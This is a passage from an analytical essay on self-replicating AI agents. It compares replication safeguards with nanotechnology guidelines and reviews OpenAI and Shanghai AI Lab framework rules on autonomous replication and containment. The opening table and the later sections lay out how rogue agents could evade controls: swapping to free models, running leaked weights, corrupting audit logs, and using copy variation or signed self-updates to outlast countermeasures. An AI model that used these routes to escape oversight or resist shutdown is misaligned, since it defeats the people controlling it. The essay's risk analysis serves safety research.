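| Make the machine depend on an artificial "vitamin" that doesn't exist in nature | The agent runs only with a licence key or a special chip | The agent can switch to a free model that needs neither |
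| Route control signals through the whole device, so that its parts don't work separately | The weights run only inside the developer's harness | Weights that leak in readable form run in other harnesses |
| Copy information without errors | Checksums and signatures | A checksum accepts any edit made before copying; a signature rules out useful edits too |
| Keep an audit trail of replication | A log of every copy | An agent that can rewrite its code may also corrupt its log, as the Toronto researchers feared their worm had done |

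These rules were voluntary, and the guidelines say that a ban that was 99.99 per cent effective would leave development to the 0.01 per cent who ignored it. A later draft, *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein, 2006), states that a sophisticated and determined adversary could get around most built-in controls. It suggests an "immune system" of defensive machines, but adds that attackers might turn this system against itself. AI models that anyone can download have the same problem, because whoever downloads one can remove its safeguards.

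Dyson thought the guidelines might be "a bit too cautious". In 2003, the guidelines influenced a bill in the US House of Representatives that called for a study of whether self-replicating nanomachines needed safety standards. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* notes that the final law called only for a study of whether molecular self-assembly was technically feasible.

### Identical copies and a single countermeasure

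Exact copying preserves the original's traits. If the original had a limit on its spending or reproduction, exact copies keep that limit, while a lineage that accumulates copying errors may lose it. If somebody built the original to do harm, exact copies will all be able to do that harm, while copying errors might disable some copies or turn them against each other.

For defenders, the main advantage of identical copies is that a countermeasure that works against one should work against all. A countermeasure might have a 90 per cent chance of working against any particular type of agent. If 1,000 rogue agents are all identical, there is a 90 per cent chance that none survive and a 10 per cent chance that all do. If they are divided into 20 types of 50 agents, and the countermeasure works or fails independently for each type, the chance that none survive is only 12 per cent.

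On average, 100 agents survive in both cases, but variation makes it much more likely that some survive, and a lineage that can regrow needs only a few. At the Toronto worm's average rate of one doubling every 38 hours, 100 survivors would become 1,000 again in a little over five days, and all of them would resist the first countermeasure. Variation therefore helps the lineage most when defenders are slow. If defenders had a second, equally effective countermeasure ready, only about ten of the 100 survivors would remain.

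Differences between copies matter only if they change how well a countermeasure works. If twenty types with different personalities all get in through the same security hole, repairing it affects them all equally. But a difference with no effect on behaviour can defeat a scanner that looks for an exact sequence of bytes, which is how a corrupted variant of the CIH virus escaped most scanners.

Variation also has disadvantages for the lineage. Suppose each agent leaves an average of 1.3 working successors when it copies itself exactly. If variation makes a quarter of the copies fail, the average drops to 0.975 and the lineage slowly dies out. Varied copies may also find it harder to cooperate than the nearly identical agents that attacked Hugging Face did.

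Whether defenders are better off facing identical or varied copies depends on how quickly the agents can do serious harm. If a united group could do it within days, before anyone had a countermeasure, defenders would be better off if copying errors made the agents fight each other or fail. If the agents needed months, identical copies would probably be easier to stop, because defenders would have time to find a countermeasure and could expect it to work against all of them.

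A well-organised rogue lineage might avoid this trade-off. Its agents could stay identical but replace themselves with a new signed version whenever defenders found a countermeasure, as software companies do with updates. The agents would have to survive long enough to receive the new version, and defenders who obtained the signing key could send every copy a valid update that shut it down. A lineage that had stopped changing, like the 12 of Hintze's populations that switched mutation off, would have no new version to send.

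### What the rules on self-replication cover

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "autonomous replication and adaptation" as the ability to survive, replicate, resist shutdown, acquire resources to maintain and expand operations, and commit illegal acts that together cause severe harm. Severe harm here means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

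Despite the word "adaptation", the definition does not mention copies that differ from the original. It also leaves out replication that depends on abilities the framework tracks separately, such as hacking. An agent that spread by breaking into well-defended machines would therefore fall under the framework's cybersecurity rules.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework makes autonomous replication a Research Category, so OpenAI studies the threat and develops ways to measure it. For Tracked Categories, OpenAI also tests models before deployment and requires safeguards once they reach a set level of ability. OpenAI said it did this because the threat models for autonomous replication were not yet mature enough for it to be a Tracked Category. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that defending only against moves one can describe in detail is "doomed", especially for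 autonomous replication. The possibility of altered copies supports this objection, since nobody can list in advance what a line of copies that keeps changing will do.

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet Californian and European rules. The framework has three levels for loss of control, and at the highest, a model can "acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures". That could include making copies, but no level mentions copying or differences between copies. OpenAI describes most of this scale as exploratory.

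These rules may change. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, focuses on containing models. The company says it favours training its most advanced models without live internet access. It also has teams of its strongest models try to escape their test environments or contact agents they should be isolated from. If containment works, no rogue lineage starts and copying errors don't matter, but containment doesn't help against a lineage that is already outside it.

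The Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework comes closer to the problem because it assesses both self-replication and misevolution. But it treats them as separate risks, and it describes self-replication as deploying "a complete, functional replica" on other machines without human supervision. A copy that works perfectly but inherits a bad habit from its parent's memory involves both risks. Researchers could test for this by letting an agent work until its memory has changed, having it copy itself along with that memory, and checking whether the copy still follows the original rules.
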